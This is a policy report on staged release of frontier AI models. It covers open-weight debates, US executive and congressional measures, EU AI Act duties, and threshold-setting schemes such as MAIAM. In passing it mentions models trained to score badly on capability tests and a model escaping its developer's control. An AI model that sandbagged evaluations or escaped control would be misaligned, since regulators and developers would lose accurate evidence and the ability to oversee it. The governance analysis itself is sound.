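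In September 2026, OpenAI also asked Congress to require models to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Large companies may want such rules to restrain reckless competitors or to burden smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes critics who suspect the second motive.

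### What people would lose

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the case against restricting open models. People who have a model's weights can look for hidden faults before they rely on it, instead of trusting the developer's account. They can also adapt it. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. A clinic or law firm can run an open model on its own computers, whereas with a closed model it would have to send confidential records to the provider and trust its promise of privacy.

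The commentary also warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a few companies. Open weights reduce this dependence partly by lowering prices. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer an open model, and that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

The total economic benefit of open-weight AI is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it, so they inferred its value from related fields, citing an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That figure covers decades of shared code, so a legislature cannot use it to estimate what delaying one model by a few months would cost.

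Staging would reduce these benefits unevenly. Researchers could do much of their work, including studying a model's internals, during a researcher stage. The clinic would get nothing from that stage, and API access would not help it either if it could not send records to an outside server. It could still use older open models, so it would lose the difference between those and the new one for as long as the wait lasted. That loss would be small if the wait were short and covered only the most capable models, but large if no model could reach the final stage.

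The duty would also impose costs on developers. Özcan and colleagues note that restricted access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. A laboratory that only wants to publish a model file may have no hosted service, and a law that made API access the compulsory first step would force it to build one or pay someone else to run one. A statute could avoid this by allowing a laboratory to submit the model for independent testing instead. Otherwise the duty would fall hardest on small developers.

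### When defenders have to wait too

Restricting attackers' access to a model also restricts defenders' access. The industry letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main worry is biology. A capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes patch a flaw within days. This objection to restricting access is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, and a law could set different waiting periods for the two.

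*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) also points out that companies use new models internally, including to build the next generation, while the public waits. Its author fears that a growing gap between internal and public models would leave society less prepared, concentrate power in a few companies and reduce the number of people able to defend against misuse. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. The author would have preferred an early release, and thinks that giving access only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefits.

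The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but calls its effect over the next few years unclear and thinks delay is probably harmful in the long run. These are judgments, not measurements, and they concern public use in general. Once anyone can use a model through an API, the public can see what it does and many defenders can work with it, even if the weights remain private. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long wait before the first public stage than against a wait before the last one.

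A staged-release law would control outsiders' access to a model but not the company's own use of it. A company could obey every stage while using the model internally to build a more powerful one. One view is that public release should be delayed only if the company also slows development and internal use. Requiring such a slowdown would take a different and more intrusive law.

### When each release is a small step

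Stein-Perlman, in *Staged release*, doubts that staging matters much for models offered only through an API. New releases rarely advance far beyond existing models, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. And if a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse, releasing slowly adds almost nothing.

He makes two exceptions. Staging matters more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or when developers are bad at testing and monitoring. He thought no company was yet doing all of this very well. The first exception also looks closer to applying than it did when he wrote, at least in cybersecurity, given the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found.

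A comment on his post points out the argument's other limit, that publishing weights is a separate question. The size of a step depends on the change in access as well as the change in capability, so publishing a model's weights can be a large step even if the model is barely better than its predecessor. Small steps can also add up, as OpenAI's successive GPT-2 releases showed.

The objection still applies to a broad law. If a new model, even with its safeguards removed, adds little to what people can already download, a compulsory wait delays its benefits and protects almost nobody. A law could avoid this by letting such models skip stages.

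### How strong the evidence must be

AI Frontiers' most fundamental objection concerns the burden of proof. Its commentary would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. In August 2025 it could still plausibly argue that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Claude Mythos Preview's results have since weakened that claim for computer security, but its weights were not public, and the results do not show that any particular open model is dangerous.

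*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes a similar rule. A government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Otherwise each party should answer for what it controls: the developer for testing and release, the builder of a product for its permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. By July 2026, Drupal's founder had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the standard for blocking, but he expected that one eventually would.

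Such evidence can be hard to get in time. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. With open weights, it is unusually clear when it becomes too late. Staging helps because an authority can collect evidence while the developer still controls the model, provided the tests examine what a downloader could do with it.

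The AI Frontiers commentary would accept, if necessary, a requirement that developers of the most advanced models obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing institutes and document a considered decision. That would already rule out immediate publication without testing. Its remaining disagreement with Özcan and colleagues is about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Under the commentary's presumption of openness, the developer could publish, while Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait until there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks.

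## Has any government required staged release so far?

As of December 2026, no government is known to have required developers to release a model in stages and pass a test before publishing its weights, though some have adopted parts of the idea. The United States invites companies to share their strongest models with the government before wider release, and in June 2026 it pressed two companies over who could use their models. The European Union has binding duties for the most capable models, and its code of practice lists staged access as one way to meet them. The US Congress is considering bills that would make review mandatory, but none of those introduced in 2026 is known to set a separate test for publishing weights.

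### An option that Washington set aside in 2024

The US government explicitly considered requiring staged release in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote a report on open-weight models under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Its chapter *Policy Approaches* gives three options: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the field and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. One possible restriction would require developers to widen access gradually while evaluating the effects. NTIA credits this idea to a public comment by Anthony Barrett, who also proposed a test for the final step. Another possible restriction would require an agency to approve a model's license terms before the developer published the weights.

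NTIA weighed the benefits and drawbacks of restrictions as a group. Restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, for example, but they would also hinder outside research and could push investment abroad. NTIA noted that narrow restrictions would have smaller drawbacks than broad ones. It did not separately assess staged release, which has smaller drawbacks than a ban if the model is eventually released.

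In its *Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, and too little to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set a threshold for each kind of risk, and consider acting once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government could then, for example, allow the public to use only hosted versions of a model or require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

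The agency also described a "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. Restrictions work best during that interval, because nobody can reliably remove a capability from circulation once the weights of a model that has it are published. Because closed models can provide early evidence of what open ones will do, NTIA wanted audits of some closed models, compulsory where the government had the authority, and criteria for deciding which models needed testing before developers published their weights.

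This is roughly the first half of a staged-release law, since it provides for testing but not for the power to refuse a release. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It also left most questions of legal authority open, suggesting that restrictions might rest on existing export law or need an act of Congress.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule controlling advanced chips and certain closed model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A company could therefore need a license to send a closed model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish weights for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

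### The June 2026 order

President Trump, who had cancelled Biden's order soon after returning to office, signed his own on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop, with other agencies, a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, which handles signals intelligence and protects military computer systems, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

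Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into this category. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order therefore allows for two restricted stages before general release, one for the government and one for selected defenders.

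The 30 days come before the partners' stage. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and no test for leaving either stage. The developer decides whether to take part and when to move to the next stage. The order rules out using this part to create compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. An agency that wanted to make the stages mandatory would need a different legal basis.

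Holding back a model is more useful if defenders get help using the time, so the order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with the government in a coordinating role. But the order defines covered models by cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was unusually useful for making a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

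BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a May draft that the administration rejected. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access before release to partners, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order sets the limit at 30 days and gives no reason for that figure.

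### The framework that leaves out open weights

The order required agencies to turn these provisions into a working framework within 60 days. They finished by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House official who confirmed this would not describe the contents. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still had not published the framework. Hess (2026) had already reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government had no plans to publish it.

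Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities but exempts open-weight models from American companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, said that the exemption extends to Chinese models.

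Developers may disagree with the government about which closed models count as state of the art. Ramkumar's sources expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to work with the government but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to. According to The Straits Times, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the loose arrangement. He said the framework had to be flexible and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of the process being completed.

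The exemption reverses the usual argument for staging by leaving out open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. One reason to look at closed models first is that NTIA expected them to show what open ones would later be able to do. But that gives the government time only while open models lag well behind, and by August several Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, rivalled leading American products.

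None of these reports describes a second review when a company publishes the weights of a model that it first offered through an API. If the exemption covers such a model as soon as its developer decides to open it, the government would review the API release, which the developer can reverse, but not the publication of the weights, which is irreversible.

The framework is voluntary, but companies may not feel free to ignore it. Industry executives told the *Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. It also notes that the framework's secrecy makes it unclear which models are covered, who has access to the framework, and whether companies are prevented from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter for staging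 because a foreign testing institute could be one of the outside groups examining a model before release.

### Two interventions in June

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the framework, according to Ramkumar. Such a request creates a restricted stage for one model. The public reports include no criteria for approving users and no date when the restriction would end.

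The same month, the administration used an export-license letter to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Semafor reported that the government had blocked foreign nationals from using the company's most advanced systems. Under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the person is in the United States. Ramkumar reported that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down.

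Nationality is a poor substitute for the vetting that a staged-release scheme would use. A foreign employee of a hospital software company might be a defender whom an early stage should include, while an American citizen could misuse the model. The restriction was also workable only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

Semafor quoted Politico's description of the result as an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape". The episodes are evidence that a government can quickly restrict access to a hosted model without a staged-release statute. They are much weaker evidence that it can run staged release well, because the companies had no published standard to meet.

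In September, Trump and leading AI companies made a broader voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams running those controls. Trump called the deal morally binding. By early December the companies had committed to creating the teams and hiring the auditors before the end of the year, and the committee was due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The reported terms cover how companies monitor their models and do not include steps for opening access to them.

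### Bills before Congress

Of the bills introduced in 2026, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring developers to wait before releasing a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

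The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The review would apply before a model's initial release and again before deployment after substantial modifications. This may leave a gap for open weights. Suppose a company passes the review, offers the model through an API for six months, and then publishes the same weights. Publishing them is neither an initial release nor a substantial modification, so the company might not need a second review unless the Commerce Department's regulations treated it as a new release. The bill would then require a review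 before a developer published weights immediately, but not before it published them at the end of a staged release.

The NSA's recommendations could close part of this gap if the agency approved a model on condition that the developer keep the weights private or return to the agency before publishing them. MeriTalk mentions no such conditions, and they would not bind the developer if the agency missed its deadline. A late review does less damage with a hosted model, because the company could still act on the NSA's findings.

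Senators have discussed a broader power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes a draft under negotiation among the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

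As of mid-September the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether "release" would include publishing a model's weights later. A power to block releases would also let officials stage them if they could approve one form of access and refuse another. The reports cover only whether the government could block a model. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

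Anthropic's draft bill would allow government action only when large-scale harm is imminent, which is a much higher bar. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

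According to Baker Botts, the framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers only the biggest developers of very large models, those with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it would also leave out a small laboratory that published a dangerous model. Revenue is a rough guide to how many people use a hosted model, but a poor guide to how widely a free, downloadable one will spread.

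The FRONTIER Act is closer to a disclosure law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a larger package they published in draft in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Accounts of the bill don't mention any power for these organisations to hold back a release, or any requirement to widen access in stages. The draft package would also override state laws on how companies build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision.

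The state laws at risk of being overridden include frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but it doesn't require the state's approval. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

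The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban systems that far exceed human abilities and temporarily halt work on some other advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation from a new cabinet department to develop or distribute qualifying models. The department would have to approve a model before deployment, and reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The control over distribution would probably cover published weights. But the license would cover a model's whole life, starting with development, and the reported provisions don't describe how a model could qualify for wider access over time.

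Older proposals in Congress would have required a separate license for open release. According to AI Frontiers, which opposes them, these repeated bipartisan proposals would have allowed open-source licenses only for low-risk frontier models and made it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed open model. A rule like this sorts models by risk, and it becomes staged release only if a developer that is refused a license can reapply with new evidence.

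Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for a mandatory, risk-based framework for frontier developers, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation. Neither position implies support for staged release.

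### The European Union's binding duties

EU law goes further than US law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will.

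These duties also apply to open-weight models. The Act exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model in Europe therefore has the same duty to reduce risk as one that offers it through an API.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a company to reduce a risk. It can also ask the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

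The Act does not require the Commission's approval before each release, though, so the company normally decides when its model is ready. Officials might be able to intervene in time if they learned in advance that a company planned to publish dangerous weights, but the Act sets no standard waiting period that would guarantee them the chance.

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists staged access among its examples of suitable safeguards. A company might limit API access to vetted users, widen access gradually as it learns from monitoring, or initially keep the weights private. These examples cover much of the access ladder. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

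Staged release is one example in a list of safeguards that also includes filtering training data and monitoring what users ask. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit the risk and the way they plan to distribute the model, so they can leave out staging if other measures are enough. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before putting a model on the market, and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining their reasoning.

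The code is less clear about what happens when a signatory moves from an API to open weights. The signatory must update its report if something materially undermines the argument that the risk is acceptable. Publishing weights could easily do that, since an argument that relied on account monitoring would no longer hold. So the code can trigger a new assessment at this last step, but the company does the assessment itself and has no fixed waiting period.

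The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission could in principle conclude that nothing less than staged access would reduce a particular model's risk enough. Staging would then be compulsory for that company under a general duty, without a law that prescribes the stages.

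### China and the United Kingdom

China requires some approval-like steps before a public launch, but they apply to AI services rather than models. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures mainly concern the content services produce. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

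The rules therefore apply more directly to a hosted chatbot than to downloadable weights. A developer that posts a model for download has not necessarily launched a service, but another company that builds a public chatbot on that model may have to go through the assessment. The measures don't require a developer to offer API access first or to wait before publishing. Z.AI gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, which the measures did not require.

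The United Kingdom has no statute governing the release of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. The institute can tell a company what it finds, but it has no legal power to keep a model at one stage of release or to stop the company from publishing weights. Like the American framework, the British arrangement relies on consent, although the institute has published much of its research.

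### Where each measure stands

The table shows the position as of December 2026. "Not reported" means published accounts of a draft or an unpublished measure do not mention the point.

| Measure | Binding force | Stages | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 and August framework | Voluntary; open-weight models reportedly exempt | Government, then trusted partners; no rule for later steps | NSA decides which models qualify; the developer decides on release | Up to 30 days of government access |
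| US request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Request by the White House | Government-approved users first | White House and OpenAI | Not reported |
| US action on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Export controls | None; foreign nationals excluded | US government | Not reported |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines; covers open weights that pose systemic risk | None prescribed | The developer first; the Commission can order restrictions | No fixed wait before release |
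| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of showing compliance | Staged access listed as an example, including keeping weights private at first | The developer, subject to the Commission's oversight | No fixed wait between steps |
| China's 2023 interim measures | Binding on covered public services | None prescribed | Chinese regulators assess services | No wait for publishing weights |
| UK testing arrangements | Voluntary | None prescribed | The developer | None in statute |
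| American AI Security Act | Bill in House committees | One review before initial release, repeated after substantial modification | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days plus a possible 30, then default release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee, under revision | None reported | The developer, with independent verification | Not reported |
| Senate draft | Unpublished; talks stalled in September | None reported | The government could block a release; courts could review the decision | Not reported |
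| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | None reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in committee | Authorisation to develop or distribute, and approval before deployment | A new federal department | Not reported |

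## Who should decide where one stage ends and the next begins?

A staged-release law creates two jobs. One is to write the general boundaries, which set out which models the law covers, what the stages are and what must be shown about a model before it moves to the next stage. The other is to rule on particular models, such as whether a company may publish a model's weights in March. Existing policies often give both jobs to the same body. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA leads work on the measure of cyber capability and also decides which models meet it.

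Setting the general boundary between stages and ruling on a particular model require different strengths. The boundary applies to every developer and includes a choice about how much risk the public should accept, so the people who write it should be accountable to the public, and they can take some time. A ruling depends on test results, and sometimes on secret information about attackers, and a company is waiting for it, so the people who make it need to be able to assess that evidence quickly.

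*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a regulator and a laboratory's own release committee. The regulator would consider questions beyond any one company, such as whether comparable models are available elsewhere, what incidents have occurred and whether it can enforce a rule across borders. The committee would study the model itself, including what it can do after malicious fine-tuning and who could do something new with it.

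### Who writes the general boundaries

A legislature has the best claim to choose the level of acceptable risk, but it is slow to correct a numerical threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require Department of Energy testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would keep elected members responsible for the threshold, but an outdated one would stay in force until both houses agreed to replace it.

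An agency can revise a threshold much faster. It can also keep the threshold secret, as the June order allows for cyber capability, which makes it hard for a company to train a model to fall just short of it. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret threshold is sensible, and a company has to ask the government whether a model crosses it.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that a new standards body make this decision. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it met thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent technical experts would sit on the body, leading AI companies would fund it, and developers would submit models for up to 30 days of review. Participation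 would be voluntary at first. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, while startups and universities with less capable models would stay outside the scheme.

Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Within days, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

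The obvious weakness is the source of funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The article recommends that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, though companies could fund shared testing tools. This seems right for staged release as well, because a company that pays someone to write an advancement test has an interest in how hard the test is.

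Formal international standards are another option, but Özcan and colleagues think bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization move too slowly. They propose that, in the meantime, government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds and document the testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

Specialists may still disagree about where the line belongs. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, which could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied general language models and warned that these were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that creating a biological threat still took substantial human expertise, but they conveyed very different levels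 of urgency. One group could therefore write a much stricter threshold than the other. This is a reason for elected politicians to decide how much risk is too much before specialists turn that decision into a test.

Courts can interpret a boundary or strike it down, but they lack the staff to design one. Developers already write their own boundaries. The catalogue of safety measures by Gipiškis and colleagues follows this practice. It lets a developer publish a model's weights after an initial closed period if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, without requiring anyone else to agree.

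### What a boundary can measure

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) divides a threshold into four parts. The construct is the property that matters, such as computing power. The metric is how to measure it, such as the number of floating-point operations. The value is the cut-off, such as 10^26, and the action is what follows when a model crosses it, such as a duty to report. Separating the parts helps to locate a mistake. If computing power is a poor guide to danger, the construct is wrong, and raising the value to 10^27 won't fix the threshold.

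A staged-release law could draw its boundaries on four main variables.

| Variable | How a developer could get around it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Stay just under the line, or train a small model on a larger model's answers | Fast, because better algorithms need less computation |
| Measured capability | Test the model half-heartedly, or train it to do badly on the test | Fast, once most new models score near the top |
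| Number or type of users | Split accounts, resell access, or pick friendly users | Slowly, but it means nothing after a download |
| Form of access | Call a wide handover of weights "research access" | Very slowly |

A threshold based on training computation has the advantage that developers know the figure early. But the Working Group points out that the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computation than many language models and still carried risks. Algorithmic progress also makes a fixed threshold less reliable. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

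Measured capability is closer to what the law is meant to control, but models can bunch together around the cut-off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A cut-off anywhere in that range would have separated models that were hard to tell apart. The paper also concludes that evaluations don't yet provide the confidence needed to withhold a model.

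A limit on the number of users can contain harm only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. How well a limit on the type of user works depends on who vets the users.

The form of access is the hardest of these to disguise, because the weights either stay on the developer's servers or leave them. It doesn't measure danger, though, so a sensible law would use several variables. Training computation could determine which companies must notify the authority, a planned change in the form of access could determine when they need a ruling, and measured capability could largely determine the ruling itself. A small model trained on, say, virus genomes would fall below the computation threshold, so it would need a separate trigger.

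### MAIAM: access tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain combine similar variables in their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM). They start from the principle that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, and that it should depend on demonstrated safety. They sort systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning, has deliberately limited capability. Anyone can use it anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
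- Tier 2, for research and development, requires more identification and monitoring as capability rises. Weights may be open or gated.
- Tier 3, for frontier systems, is open only to vetted organisations, which use it under logging and can lose their access. Nobody can download the weights publicly.

A regulator would assign each system to a tier based on four factors. It would measure capability by training computation, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities, and the tests for dangerous abilities should count most at the line between Tiers 2 and 3. It would rate autonomy on a five-step scale from zero, for a system that only answers prompts, to four, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. The domain of use matters because an error is worse in running a power grid than in a homework tool. The last factor combines the system's declared purpose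 with its safety record.

Each factor points to a tier, and the system is placed in the highest one. In the paper's notation, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). For example, a tutoring system might point to Tier 1 on purpose and domain and to Tier 2 on capability, but also work for long periods with authority to act on other computer systems. If its autonomy points to Tier 3, the whole system belongs in Tier 3, and the company can't lower the tier by calling the product educational.

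Taking the highest score closes many loopholes, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the four measures had an independent 10% chance of scoring too high, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. That may be acceptable where a mistaken release can't be undone, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary hosted product, where the developer could correct the mistake later.

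Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, checking the developer's stated purpose and safety evidence. An international body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. A system that hasn't yet been shown to be safe, or whose safeguards people have removed, would get the narrowest access in its tier or move provisionally to the next tier up.

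Under Toh and Jain's scheme, good safety evidence widens access to a model only within its tier, so a Tier 3 model can't qualify for open release by passing tests. It would become downloadable only if the regulator moved the boundary between tiers, perhaps because newer models had become much more capable. The power to update the boundaries matters more than the power to assign a single model to a tier. Toh and Jain don't give a numerical boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 or a timetable for revising it. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on capable institutions and a young science of evaluation, and that it concentrates the strongest systems in fewer hands.

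### Who rules on a particular model

A security agency knows things that other candidates don't, such as what attackers are trying to do and where they are stuck. It can also move quickly. After the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, the company halted access to them on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

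The same episode shows how hard it is to hold this kind of decision-maker to account. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. Eastland and Cook reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had changed its own release at the government's request, told officials that the actions were excessive for the safety problems identified. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right.

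A civilian regulator could separate testing from the power to stop a release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies. The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal of 30 November would leave the compulsory tests to state agencies or licensed third parties and give evaluators the same sort of access as a company's employees.

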